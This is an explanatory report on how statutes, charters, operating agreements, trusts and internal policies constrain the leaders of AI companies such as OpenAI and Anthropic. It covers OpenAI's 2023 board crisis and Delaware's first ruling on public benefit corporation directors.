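# Law, charters and operating agreements: what constrains the leaders of an AI company

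## What are charters, operating agreements and statutes, and how does each bind a company's leaders?

The leaders of an AI company are bound by the law, which legislatures and courts make, and by the charters, bylaws, contracts and policies that the company, its founders and its investors write. These documents settle who holds power and what they may do with it. In the United States, most law on how companies govern themselves comes from the states, and Delaware's matters most for advanced AI because OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated there.

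Delaware's *General Corporation Law* puts a board of directors in charge of a corporation's business unless the charter provides otherwise. Stockholders elect the directors and can ordinarily remove them by majority vote, with or without a reason. The board usually appoints the chief executive and the other officers. Anyone who controls enough votes therefore has power over the company without sitting on its board, so rules meant to constrain leaders have to cover that person too.

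### The documents a company writes

A *charter*, formally the certificate of incorporation, is the document that founders file with the state to create a corporation. The Delaware Code mainly requires it to state the company's name, an address in the state, the classes of stock and a purpose, which can be just "any lawful act or activity". The optional terms matter more, because founders can use them to limit the directors' powers, require more than a majority vote for chosen decisions, or give one class of shares its own right to elect directors.

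OpenAI Group, the company that has run OpenAI's business since October 2025, has a 30-page charter, according to a filing agent's post, *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*. The charter provides for a special Class N stock, held by the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. The Foundation's board alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors, as the company confirmed in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding*, which it signed with the state in October 2025. Changing a charter ordinarily takes a board resolution and the votes of a majority of the stock. People who buy shares later accept the terms already in place, as a textbook on Open Casebook points out.

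*Bylaws* set a corporation's rules of procedure, such as how many directors it has, how they meet and which officers it appoints. They rank below the charter, and a bylaw that conflicts with the charter or with state law has no force. Stockholders can always amend them, and directors can too if the charter grants them the power. At OpenAI Group, a bylaw change that would single out the Class N stock for harm also needs the Foundation's written approval.

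Under the Delaware Code's *Limited Liability Company Act*, the founders of a limited liability company (LLC) file a short certificate that has to contain little more than a name and an address. They put the rest into an *operating agreement*, a contract among the company's members (its owners) that usually stays private. Much of the agreement covers routine administration. In an agreement from OpenAI (2023), for instance, members may not transfer an interest if the transfer would force the company to register it under federal securities law. But an operating agreement can also set the company's purpose. OpenAI's main business was an LLC until 2025, and its operating agreement put the charitable mission above all else, according to Not For Private Gain, a campaign of open letters against the company's restructuring.

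An *investors' agreement* is a contract between a company and some of its stockholders. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes the usual bargain in a start-up, in which venture capital firms invest in exchange for board seats and preferred shares, often with a veto over major decisions. A Delaware corporation may promise its stockholders not to take certain actions, or to get a named person's consent first. Under the Delaware Code, a court will not enforce such a promise against the company if it contradicts the charter. OpenAI's case is unusual because the stockholder is a nonprofit and the subject is safety. In 2025, the company promised that Group would sign a contract with the Foundation giving the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee the right to approve Group's safety and security decisions.

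In a *trust agreement*, someone hands property to trustees, who must use it for a stated purpose or for other people's benefit. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single Class T share, which has no economic rights but lets the trust elect a majority of the directors. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, describes five trustees with no financial stake in the company and a "failsafe" that lets a large enough majority of stockholders change the arrangement. The trust agreement binds the trustees, but the share's voting power must come from the company's charter or a board resolution under it, because the Delaware Code recognizes special voting rights only if they are set out there.

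The last kind of rule is *internal policy*, which a company makes for itself and its staff. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard turns six general principles into rules that its teams must follow before they deploy a system. A conference presentation, *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026), reports more than 900 submissions to the company's internal review of sensitive uses, so the policy has a working review process behind it. A *safety framework*, which sets out how a developer tests for severe risks and responds to any it finds, is also an internal policy, even when the company publishes it. Employees follow these rules because the company employs them. Outsiders ordinarily have no right to enforce them, and the executives who wrote a policy can usually rewrite it.

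### Statutes, and the rules that parties may not change

A *statute* is a law that a legislature enacts, and it binds a company whether or not anyone there agreed to it. OpenAI negotiated with California, for example, because of the state's Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act. The act gives the attorney general the main responsibility for supervising charitable assets, including those of out-of-state nonprofits that operate in California.

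Much of corporate law, by contrast, consists of default rules, which apply only where the company's own documents leave a point open. The clearest example is the treatment of fiduciary duty in an LLC. Fiduciary duty is the legal duty of directors and others in control to act with care and loyalty toward those they serve. If the operating agreement doesn't address these duties, Delaware courts borrow them from corporate law and impose them on the LLC's managers, as the law firm Weil explains in *Contractually Reimposing Fiduciary Duties in an LLC Operating Agreement*. The members can also abolish the duties altogether, but the agreement must make that intention "plain and unambiguous," as another firm, Morris James, notes in *Chancery Addresses Whether LLC Agreement Modified or Eliminated Fiduciary Duties*.

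The one thing the Delaware Code forbids an LLC's members to eliminate is the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, an unwritten term that stops one party from using the letter of a contract to cheat another of the bargain. *Are Delaware LLC Members Status Fiduciaries Imbued With Loyalty?*, by the law professor Bishop, therefore treats the state's whole LLC Act as a set of defaults with a single warning against bad faith.

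Founders of a corporation have less freedom. Their charter may excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, as many charters do, but not for disloyalty, bad faith, a knowing violation of law or an improper personal profit. Officers get less protection, and a careless chief executive can still owe damages when the company sues or when a stockholder sues on its behalf. The law also requires every director to be a natural person, so neither another company nor an AI system can serve on the board.

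The legislature can change which rules are default and which are mandatory. Delaware expressly reserves the power to amend its LLC statute, and amendments ordinarily apply to existing companies, so even careful drafting cannot protect an operating agreement from such changes.

### Care, loyalty and the right to sue

The duty of care requires leaders to inform themselves before they decide. The duty of loyalty requires them to put the interests they serve ahead of their own. Suppose a director of an AI developer also owns part of a firm that sells it chips. Delaware law does not ban the developer from buying the chips, and the director cannot be held liable for damages over the conflict if disinterested directors approve the deal in good faith and knowing the facts, if disinterested stockholders approve it, or if the terms are fair to the company and its stockholders.

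A company's legal form determines whom its leaders serve. Leaders of an ordinary corporation serve the company and its stockholders. OpenAI Group and Anthropic are public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must balance stockholders' returns, the interests of people the company affects and a public benefit named in the charter. The directors of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owe their duties to the nonprofit, its mission and its public beneficiaries.

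Courts enforce these duties with restraint. Under the *business judgment rule*, which judges developed case by case, a court does not second-guess a decision if the directors were informed, had no personal stake and acted in good faith. The statute also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers and experts. If a board reads a report on a new model's dangerous capabilities, discusses it and votes to release the model anyway, a stockholder who sues because they think the decision unwise will very probably lose. A board that voted to hold the model back would have much the same protection. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* makes this point about corporate form in general, which it says leaves leaders free to choose without directing their choice.

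The business judgment rule does not protect directors who knowingly cause the company to break the law, and no charter can waive their liability for doing so. A statute that required a safety test would therefore bind the company directly and also expose directors to liability if they knowingly had the company skip the test.

Even a clear breach may have no legal consequences if nobody has *standing*, the right to bring a particular claim to court. In corporate law, few people have it. When a corporation acts beyond its lawful powers, the Delaware Code lets a stockholder ask a court to stop the act. The corporation can sue the directors or officers responsible for its loss, if necessary through stockholders who sue on its behalf. The state attorney general can seek an order against the unauthorized business, or even the corporation's dissolution. The list does not include customers, employees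 or bystanders. They can sue over their own contracts or injuries, but a ChatGPT user has no general right to make OpenAI's directors obey the charter.

### Why Delaware law follows a company to California

OpenAI is headquartered in California, but Delaware law governs its directors' duties, as its 2025 agreement with the California Attorney General acknowledges. Under the *internal affairs rule*, the law of the state of incorporation governs relations among a corporation, its directors, its officers and its stockholders, wherever the corporation operates. Without this rule, directors of a company that does business in many states might owe a different version of the same duty in each.

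Founders therefore choose their corporate law when they choose where to file. Elon Musk's xAI, for example, filed in Nevada in March 2023. But the rule covers only internal relations, so California can still regulate how a Delaware company treats users, workers or charitable assets in California.

### Four questions for every instrument

The table compares the instruments by who writes them, who can change them, who can enforce them, and what happens after a breach. It shows the usual answers, but particular documents often differ.

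| Instrument | Who writes it | Who can change it | Who can enforce it | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | Founders, who file it with the state | Board and stockholders together, plus any share class with a veto | Stockholders, the company and, for unauthorized business, the attorney general | A court order against the act; sometimes damages from directors or officers; dissolution in extreme cases |
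| Bylaws | Founders or the first directors | Stockholders; directors too, if the charter grants the power | Stockholders and the company | A court order, or a ruling that the act has no effect |
| Operating agreement | The LLC's members | The members, by the method in the agreement | Members and others with rights under the agreement | Contract remedies, which the agreement can cut back except for bad-faith breach of the implied covenant |
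| Investors' agreement | The company and its investors | The parties | The parties | Damages or an order to perform |
| Trust agreement | The person or company that sets up the trust | Whoever the agreement names; at Anthropic, a stockholder supermajority can act without the trustees | Trustees and others whom the agreement or trust law names | A court order or a trustee's removal |
| Internal policy | Executives or the board | Executives or the board, usually at will | The company, against its own staff | Discipline for staff; for leaders, mainly reputation, unless another law applies |
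| Statute | A legislature | A legislature | Whoever the statute names: an attorney general, an agency or, in some cases, private people | Fines, damages or court orders, as the statute provides |

Charters and operating agreements differ most from statutes in who can enforce them. Company documents mostly give rights to insiders such as stockholders, members, directors and trustees. Statutes can give rights to the public and the state, although many do not, and Delaware's corporate statute also gives most of its remedies to insiders. The difference matters because insiders may gain from a breach they have the right to challenge. An investor who could sue over a neglected safety promise has little reason to do so if the neglect brought a product to market sooner.

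Outsiders sometimes obtain rights by agreement if they have bargaining power. Delaware's attorney general is to receive advance notice of significant governance changes at OpenAI, according to the state's announcement, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware News, 2025). California can take a dispute over its own agreement with OpenAI to a San Francisco court. California's bargaining power came from a statute that already put charitable assets under its attorney general's supervision, and ordinary members of the public have nothing comparable.

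### The OpenAI Charter of 2018

Despite its name, the OpenAI Charter of 2018 is a statement of principles on the company's website, not a corporate charter. The original nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., already had a corporate charter, a certificate of incorporation delivered to Delaware's Secretary of State on December 8, 2015. A copy appears in papers from OpenAI (2017).

OpenAI's 2018 charter borrows legal language, declaring, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." The company also promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before it does. The charter defines such intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger for the promise would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But the charter has no clause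 on who may enforce these promises or how the company may amend them, and humanity has no standing in the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears corporate disputes. The charter belongs with the internal policies on all four questions.

The 2025 agreement with California changed this only slightly. OpenAI promised in it that Group "will publish" the 2018 OpenAI Charter, described as the principles Group will use to carry out its mission. The agreement explicitly requires Group only to publish the principles, though a lawyer for the state could try to argue that the description implies a duty to follow them.

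OpenAI's chief executive has since published five more principles in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which does not mention the earlier text. He writes that the company must be "prepared to update our positions as we learn more" and promises to be open about when and why the principles change, but this does not stop the company from changing them. Corporate law requires neither a filing nor a stockholder vote for such a change. To change the mission in OpenAI Group's corporate charter, however, the company needs the Foundation's written approval, and the Foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it consents.

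## What did OpenAI's operating agreement allow, and what happened when its board acted in 2023?

Between 2019 and 2025, OpenAI ran its business through a for-profit subsidiary, at first a limited partnership and later an LLC. The contract among the subsidiary's owners put OpenAI's mission ahead of profit, and the board of the OpenAI nonprofit controlled the subsidiary. These arrangements gave the mission more legal support than published principles could. In November 2023 the board used its control to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but agreed to take him back five days later.

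### How far Delaware lets an operating agreement go

Delaware's stated policy is to give LLC agreements as much force as it can. Section 18-1101 of the Delaware Code lets members expand or abolish fiduciary duties, so the founders of an AI company could make safety the managers' first duty, or release a controlling investor from fiduciary duties to anyone else. Unless the agreement provides otherwise, a manager who relies on it in good faith is not liable for breach of fiduciary duty. A manager who gave up a profitable contract because the agreement put safety first would have a good defense.

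The members can't remove the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, but it is a weak substitute for a fiduciary duty. A fiduciary has to treat the company and its members fairly, while the covenant only requires a party to act in good faith toward the contract's own terms and purpose, as Morris James' *Chancery Rejects Attempt to Disguise Breach of Fiduciary Duty Claim* (2025) explains.

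The case behind that article, *Khan v. Warburg Pincus*, concerned a chain of urgent-care clinics. The private equity firm Warburg Pincus held 60 percent of the LLC that owned the clinics, and a group of physicians held 17 percent. The operating agreement waived fiduciary duties and let the firm act "exclusively" in its own interests as long as it complied with the agreement. When VillageMD bought the business for about $9 billion, Warburg's side received only cash, while the physicians' side received cash and VillageMD shares. About a year later, news came of a write-down of roughly $12 billion related to VillageMD, and members on the physicians' side sued.

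The Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the suit in April 2025, and the state's Supreme Court affirmed the dismissal (Kaplan and Lutz, 2026, *Delaware LLC Parties Cannot Bypass Fiduciary Waivers via Implied Covenant*). The judge first considered whether the contract was silent about the disputed conduct and found that it was not, because the agreement allowed amendments that hurt one class of members if that class consented, and the physicians' class had consented. Since the contract left no gap, the court refused to use the implied covenant to restore duties that the members had waived.

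This reasoning can help or hurt a company's mission. Investors who sign an agreement that puts safety before profit will struggle to use the covenant to recover lost profits. But if an agreement expressly lets managers put profit first, the covenant will not require them to be careful with dangerous technology.

An operating agreement's terms can also make it easy or very hard to change. The act's subchapter on members, which opens with the Delaware Code's *§ 18-301. Admission of members*, allows an agreement that some people can amend without any member's vote. It also allows one that nobody can amend without an outsider's approval, so an AI company could give an independent safety body a veto over changes to its mission. If the agreement has no terms on amendments, all the members must approve them, at least in LLCs formed since 2012.

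A merger can provide a way around even a careful amendment clause. In *Campus Eye*, a 2024 case, the Delaware Court of Chancery upheld an amendment that took effect through a merger, although it had recently found a direct attempt at the same amendment invalid. The LLC Act's default rule applied because the agreement didn't explicitly ban amendment by merger, according to McCarter & English's *Delaware Chancery Court Reminds Parties That the LLC Act Will Fill Gaps*. Founders who want to protect a mission clause need to bar amendment by merger as well.

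Outsiders usually can't check whether they have done so, because the public has no right to see the agreement. A member can demand a copy for a purpose related to the member's interest in the company, and can go to court if the company refuses. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, note that OpenAI did not file its operating agreement publicly. Outsiders have had to piece together its terms from a notice to investors, OpenAI's website and the nonprofit's tax returns.

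### The structure of 2019

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. Its directors chose their own successors. If a director breached a fiduciary duty, the other directors or the state attorney general could sue, but under Delaware law donors could not, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review* (2025).

The founders argued about control before they took any investors' money. Altman testified in 2026 that Elon Musk, a co-founder and early funder, had wanted "total control" of any for-profit company at the start and had promised to reduce it later. He said that when the other founders asked what would happen to OpenAI if Musk died, Musk replied that he might pass it on to his children (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*). Altman was defending himself against a lawsuit by Musk and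 had reason to tell the story this way, but his account fits the structure OpenAI later adopted, which gave control to a board rather than to any founder or investor.

By 2019 the directors had decided that donations would not pay for their plans. To take $1 billion from Microsoft, they moved the business and all the nonprofit's employees into the for-profit subsidiary. By Fried and Reiter's account, Microsoft eventually committed up to $13 billion and held 49 percent. The nonprofit, the employees and other investors held the rest through a holding company. The nonprofit's directors still had full control, and the independent directors could not hold any financial interest in the business. But the nonprofit dropped the claim to be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" from its mission statement.

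OpenAI warned every investor in writing that they could lose all their money. It said they would be wise to view any investment "in the spirit of a donation", because it was hard to know what role money would play after artificial general intelligence arrived. The notice also placed the company's duty to its mission above any obligation to make a profit.

A warning of this kind mainly protects a company from investors who later claim that it misled them. But according to the nonprofit's 2021 tax return, the subsidiary's partnership agreement also required the subsidiary "to give priority to exempt purposes over maximizing profits for the other participants". Exempt purposes are the charitable aims that earn a nonprofit its tax exemption. Few people could have enforced this requirement. The investors were parties to the arrangement, but they had little reason to sue because it put the mission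 above their returns. In practice, the mission's priority therefore depended on the nonprofit's board.

### How the profit cap worked

Investors also agreed to limit their profits to at most 100 times what they put in. Under a 100-times cap, someone who invested $10 million could receive no more than $1 billion. If the stake would otherwise have brought in $1.5 billion, the remaining $500 million would go to the nonprofit for its mission. The nonprofit would get nothing from the cap if the stake brought in $1 billion or less.

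*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that 100 times Microsoft's $13 billion investment is $1.3 trillion, so a cap at that level would reduce Microsoft's profit only if OpenAI became one of the largest companies in the world. By May 2026 OpenAI was valued at $852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026), and Microsoft's share of that would still have been far below such a cap. An investor who bought in much earlier, when the company was worth little, could have reached the limit sooner.

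An investor still below the cap had the same reason as any stockholder to want fast, profitable releases. The cap determined who would receive an extraordinary profit, but it did little to control how the company earned it. OpenAI separately promised that licenses to artificial general intelligence, its ultimate goal, would benefit the nonprofit and humanity instead of the investors. This promise could have cost investors much more than the cap, but it would take effect only once OpenAI had built such a system, and someone would have had to decide whether it had.

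### November 17 to 22, 2023

On the morning of Friday, November 17, the nonprofit's board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the president, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University; Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive; and Tasha McCauley, a management scientist at the RAND Corporation.

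At noon, on a video call without Brockman, the board told Altman it was removing him as chief executive and director. The board wrote in its public statement that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Brockman resigned in protest, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Microsoft learned of the decision only minutes before the public did.

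Microsoft reaffirmed its partnership with OpenAI the same day, but in private it pressed hard for Altman's return, as did Thrive Capital and other investors. Altman and OpenAI's senior managers negotiated with the board directly. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, accused the directors of violating their fiduciary duties and told them it could not be their duty to let the company die. One director answered, "The destruction of the company could be consistent with the board's mission."

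The board held out through the weekend. On November 19 it replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch, and told employees in a memo that dismissing Altman was the only way to defend OpenAI's mission. Microsoft responded by announcing that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there, and assured all OpenAI employees that they could have jobs too.

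On November 20, about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati and Sutskever both signed it. Sutskever had taken part in the dismissal and now said publicly that he regretted it.

The board gave in on November 22. Altman returned as chief executive but did not rejoin the board until March 2024. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings but later gave it up because of antitrust concerns.

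### What sworn testimony changed

Early press reports described the dismissal largely as a fight over safety. Journalists wrote that some directors thought Altman was releasing products too quickly, and that he had clashed with Toner over a research paper in which she criticized OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. The directors and executives first testified publicly under oath in the spring of 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in Oakland, and most of them talked about honesty.

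Toner testified by video that the board had acted on "a pattern of behavior" and that there was "no one single cause". The pattern concerned Altman's candor and his resistance to the board's oversight. She said the process started when Sutskever came to her with his own concerns. Sutskever, who reversed his position on November 20, confirmed that he had written a memo about Altman for the board in 2023 and said he had spent months gathering evidence.

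Murati's testimony gave some idea of what may have worried the directors. She said that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person "completely the opposite", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). In one example, she said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. This was incorrect, and when a lawyer asked whether she thought he had been telling the truth, she answered no. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) relays this exchange from a report in The Verge.

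Shivon Zilis, a former board member, said the directors had "voiced extreme concern" that OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022 without any communication with them.

Altman rejected this description, telling the jury, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." When Musk's lawyer listed accusations by former directors, Altman mostly asked the lawyer to point to specific testimony or said he was not aware of them.

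There are good reasons to be cautious about all of these witnesses. Toner and McCauley lost their board seats in the affair, and Murati now runs a competing company. Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. Mint's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Come Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* reports that the judge said the trial "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe". The jury rejected Musk's suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the suit was about OpenAI's turn toward profit, so the verdict did not settle whether the board had been right about Altman.

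If the testimony is broadly accurate, the board dismissed the chief executive at least partly because it no longer believed him, not simply because the mission conflicted with profit. Any company's board may do that without an unusual operating agreement. Safety was still part of the dispute, because directors who hear about releases late, or who can't rely on what the chief executive tells people about safety reviews, can't judge whether the company is keeping to its mission. The special terms of OpenAI's structure probably mattered more after the dismissal, when Kwon argued that the directors had a duty to save the company.

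### What the board could order and what it could not

Kwon's argument would have been serious at an ordinary corporation, but it was weak at OpenAI because the directors owed their duties to the nonprofit's purposes. Fried and Reiter conclude that no fiduciary duty stopped the directors from harming the subsidiary's investors. Outsiders cannot fully confirm that without the operating agreement, but the notice to investors and the clause in the tax return support it. An investor who sued over the dismissal would probably have met the same difficulty as the physicians in the Warburg case, since the documents already covered the conflict between mission and profit. The directors still had to inform themselves and act in good faith, but if they did, the director who spoke of destroying the company was probably right about the law.

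The investors also had no vote with which to remove the board. Microsoft's 49 percent did not give it a single seat.

The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it could not make 700 employees work for his successor. Skilled AI developers were in such demand that the employees could easily have found work elsewhere, and Microsoft had offered to hire all of them.

OpenAI also depended on Microsoft for computing. Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be more or less paralyzed if Microsoft cut it off from its servers, and much of Microsoft's investment seems to have been credit for its cloud services instead of cash. Microsoft had its own reasons to want a quick settlement, because its share price fell when news of the dismissal broke.

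Other investors could threaten to stop buying employees' shares. OpenAI's employees had few chances to sell, and during the crisis outside investors were pulling out of deals to buy their shares and considering whether to value them at zero. This put pressure on the employees, who in turn pressured the board.

The board gave way because it might otherwise have been left in charge of a company with almost no staff, not because a court had ruled against it. Nobody knows how many of the 700 employees who threatened to leave would have done so, since the board never tested the threat, but losing even a fraction of them could have done lasting damage.

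### Why the dismissal failed

The way the directors went about it may be partly to blame. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* speculates that the board misjudged its own power. Its members answered to no shareholders and were far removed from the employees' daily life and from the subsidiary's dependence on Microsoft. The chapter also cites research on companies owned by foundations, which are more common in Europe. These companies seem to do well when the foundation's directors think of themselves as virtual owners of the business, and OpenAI's directors may have been too distant for that.

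The trial produced some support for this view. Sutskever had months of evidence, yet the public statement made only one general charge. Murati, whom the board had chosen as Altman's replacement, had to press the directors for a fuller justification. The board might have kept more people on its side if it had explained its decision to the staff and secured its new chief executive's support.

The board might still have lost even if it had explained itself better. Murati already knew about the conduct she described and distrusted Altman on important matters, but she testified that she wanted him to remain chief executive. She feared that OpenAI would fall apart without him, and a better explanation would probably not have removed that fear.

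The *Harvard Law Review* chapter's main argument is about money. It starts from *amoral drift*, a term the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use for companies' tendency to shed social commitments under market pressure. In their model, a bidder offers to buy the company and run it more profitably by, say, polluting more. Each stockholder has too few votes to feel responsible for the result, so even those who dislike pollution may sell. Managers who want to keep their jobs therefore start polluting before a bidder arrives.

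OpenAI had protected its board from stockholders, but it had given stakes in its profits to its employees and Microsoft, and it needed both to operate. The chapter calls them "superstakeholders". An employee who receives only a salary tends to want a stable employer, while one with a large stake gains much more if the company grows quickly, and so may accept more risk. In February 2024, three months after the crisis, OpenAI's employees could sell shares at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

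This gives a plausible motive for the letter. But the employees may also have signed out of loyalty to Altman, fear for their jobs, or anger at directors who had not explained themselves. Nearly everyone signed, so the number of signatures does not separate these motives. Comparing employees with large and small stakes would help more, but the chapter does not include that comparison.

If equity is the problem, a company could change how it pays people. The chapter discusses giving employees more shares when the company meets safety goals and fewer when it fails. But someone would have to measure safety, and a board that had itself drifted toward profit could choose measures that are easy to meet. The shares would also typically pay out after about three years, while the worst harms might come much later. The company could instead pay staff in cash, raised by selling bonds that it need not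 repay if it keeps to its social goals, but few lenders may be willing to buy them.

Toner said in December 2023 that the directors had wanted to make OpenAI "more able to achieve its mission". In May 2024 she and McCauley argued in *The Economist* that AI companies must not govern themselves, and pointed to the departure of senior safety staff after Altman's return. They were defending their own decision, but Murati and Sutskever, whom press reports counted among the more safety-minded leaders, did leave to found their own companies. Fried and Reiter take these departures as a sign that the board damaged the mission it meant to protect. It is hard to tell how many of these people would have left even if the board had not acted, because those already unhappy with Altman had reason to go.

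The law professor Roberto Tallarita puts more weight on OpenAI's need for capital. Because companies like OpenAI need such large investments, he wrote in December 2023, "even creative governance structures will struggle to tame the profit motive". Fried and Reiter quote him as representative of the usual criticism of such structures. The need for capital came before the causes cited in the other explanations and partly accounts for them. Microsoft and OpenAI's employees, the two groups that defeated the board in 2023, had their leverage and their stakes in the company partly because it was short of money. OpenAI turned to Microsoft in 2019 because donations would not pay for its research, and it paid employees partly in equity because young companies rarely have enough cash to compete for scarce talent.

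The later history of the profit cap fits this explanation too. OpenAI had warned its investors that the mission came first, and they had accepted the cap when they invested. But the company needed new investors, who were free to ask for different terms. In December 2024 OpenAI announced plans to replace the LLC with a public benefit corporation that had no cap. Fried and Reiter think it did so at least partly because SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, had made new funding conditional on such a change. The cap ended when OpenAI restructured in October 2025.

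## What does a public benefit corporation's charter require of its directors?

OpenAI replaced its LLC with a public benefit corporation, a form of company that Delaware has offered since 2013 and that Anthropic already used. A public benefit corporation's directors must consider more than stockholders' returns, but the law lets them decide how much weight to give everything else.

### The three interests

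The rules for public benefit corporations (PBCs) take up eight short sections, 361 to 368, of Delaware's corporation law. A PBC follows ordinary corporate law wherever these sections have no special rule, according to the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*.

Every PBC's charter has to name at least one specific public benefit, which Section 362 defines as a positive effect, or a reduction of negative effects, on people, communities or interests other than stockholders in their capacity as stockholders. Under this definition, an AI company could promise to benefit humanity or only to improve the security of hospital computers. Founders are free to choose the broader promise, though a judge could tell much more easily whether the company had kept the narrower one.

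Section 365(a) requires the board to balance the public benefit named in the company's charter with the stockholders' financial interests and the best interests of the people whom the company's conduct materially affects. For an AI developer, those people could include users, employees and the victims of cyberattacks that its models make easier. The statute does not weight or rank the three interests. OpenAI's charter adds a clause on safety decisions, which two attorneys general obtained in 2025, but a PBC without such a clause has only the general balancing requirement.

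This makes it easy for a board to describe a profitable decision as good for the mission. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026), the law professors Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg point out that "beneficial AI" isn't a precise standard for running a company. They write that OpenAI can present a Pentagon contract as an investment that pays for both better AI and its parent's charity. They think Anthropic would find that harder because its controlling trust exists to oversee the mission rather than collect profits. Since both companies are Delaware PBCs, any difference must come from other parts of their structure.

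### How a court reviews the balance

Section 365(b) gives directors a *safe harbor*, a set of conditions that protect anyone who meets them. When a decision involves the balance, a director satisfies their fiduciary duties if they are informed and disinterested, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" the decision.

For 13 years, no court had ruled on what these words require of PBC directors. The first ruling came on July 29, 2026, as Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco explain in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. The case concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students. In January 2025, MPower was about to break a promise to its lenders to keep at least $17 million in cash. Two investment funds, which already held about a quarter of its stock and nearly $109 million of its debt, offered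 new money if they could convert the old debt into shares. They would pay $2.25 a share, compared with $15.50 in the last funding round in 2021, and would end up with nearly 85 percent of the company.

MPower's board gave the decision to a committee of three independent directors, who hired their own lawyers and financial adviser. Holders of more than half the stock objected and asked for a vote. The committee approved the deal without a vote, and a group of stockholders sued.

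The judge, Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook, dismissed the case. An ordinary corporation's directors must seek the best price for stockholders when they sell control of the company, a rule known as *Revlon* after a 1986 case. Cook (2026), in *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P*, held that PBC directors are not bound by this rule, because they could not maximize the price while balancing three interests. He left open whether courts should still examine a PBC's sale of control more closely than its everyday decisions, perhaps by asking whether the directors balanced the interests reasonably.

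Cook did not need to answer because the stockholders had not overcome the safe harbor. They accepted that the committee was disinterested, so they had to show that it was uninformed. They complained that it had not looked hard enough for a better offer, but this concerned only their own money. Cook ruled that a challenge has to address how directors informed themselves about all three interests. The stockholders later argued that the committee had done no balancing at all, but by then it was too late to add that claim. They also had no evidence for it, and had never used their right to ask for the company's records, which might have provided some.

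It's unclear how this reasoning would apply to a suit about safety. A stockholder might show that a board studied the profits from a new model in detail and never asked about the danger to the public. That would be the reverse of the MPower complaint, and a court might find that the board was uninformed about an interest it had to consider. But the court might also fault the stockholder for challenging only part of the board's balancing of interests.

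The last condition of the safe harbor proved very easy for directors to meet, because Cook read it as a ban on *waste*, which under Delaware law means giving something up for essentially nothing. MPower had received money it urgently needed, so there was no waste, even if the price was bad.

Cook's ruling also protects outsiders who press a board to act. If the safe harbor applies, the directors have breached no duty, so nobody else can be liable for helping them breach one. The same reasoning would protect an investor who pushed an AI company's board into an early release. The ruling comes from a trial court, and Delaware's Supreme Court could read the statute differently, but it is the best guide available for now.

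### One model, two decisions

Suppose a privately held PBC has a new model ready. Its charter names the safe development of AI as its public benefit. The finance staff expect the model to earn $1 billion in its first six months. The safety team warns that the model could help an amateur break into hospital networks, and asks to delay the release by six months to fix the problem.

In the first version of the story, the board grants the delay, and an investor sues over the lost billion. The investor would almost certainly lose. The directors were informed, because they read both reports and discussed what the delay would mean for stockholders, hospitals and the company's mission. None of them had a personal stake in the outcome beyond their shares. The company also got a safer product and less risk of a scandal in return for the lost money.

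An ordinary corporation's directors could probably delay the model too, but under the usual rule, as Cook describes it, they may consider other people only as a means of serving stockholders. They would have to argue that an attack on a hospital would eventually hurt the share price, while PBC directors can cite the harm to patients as a reason in itself.

In the second version, the same board reads the same reports and releases the model at once, with a filter that the safety team considers too weak. A stockholder who cares about safety sues. But the directors knew about the danger and weighed it against the revenue and the model's usefulness to customers. Many sensible people might think the directors were wrong, but the stockholder would have to show that no sensible person could have agreed with them. If the MPower ruling is right, the stockholder would instead have to show that the company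 gave something up and got nothing back. With $1 billion coming in, the stockholder has no realistic chance of winning.

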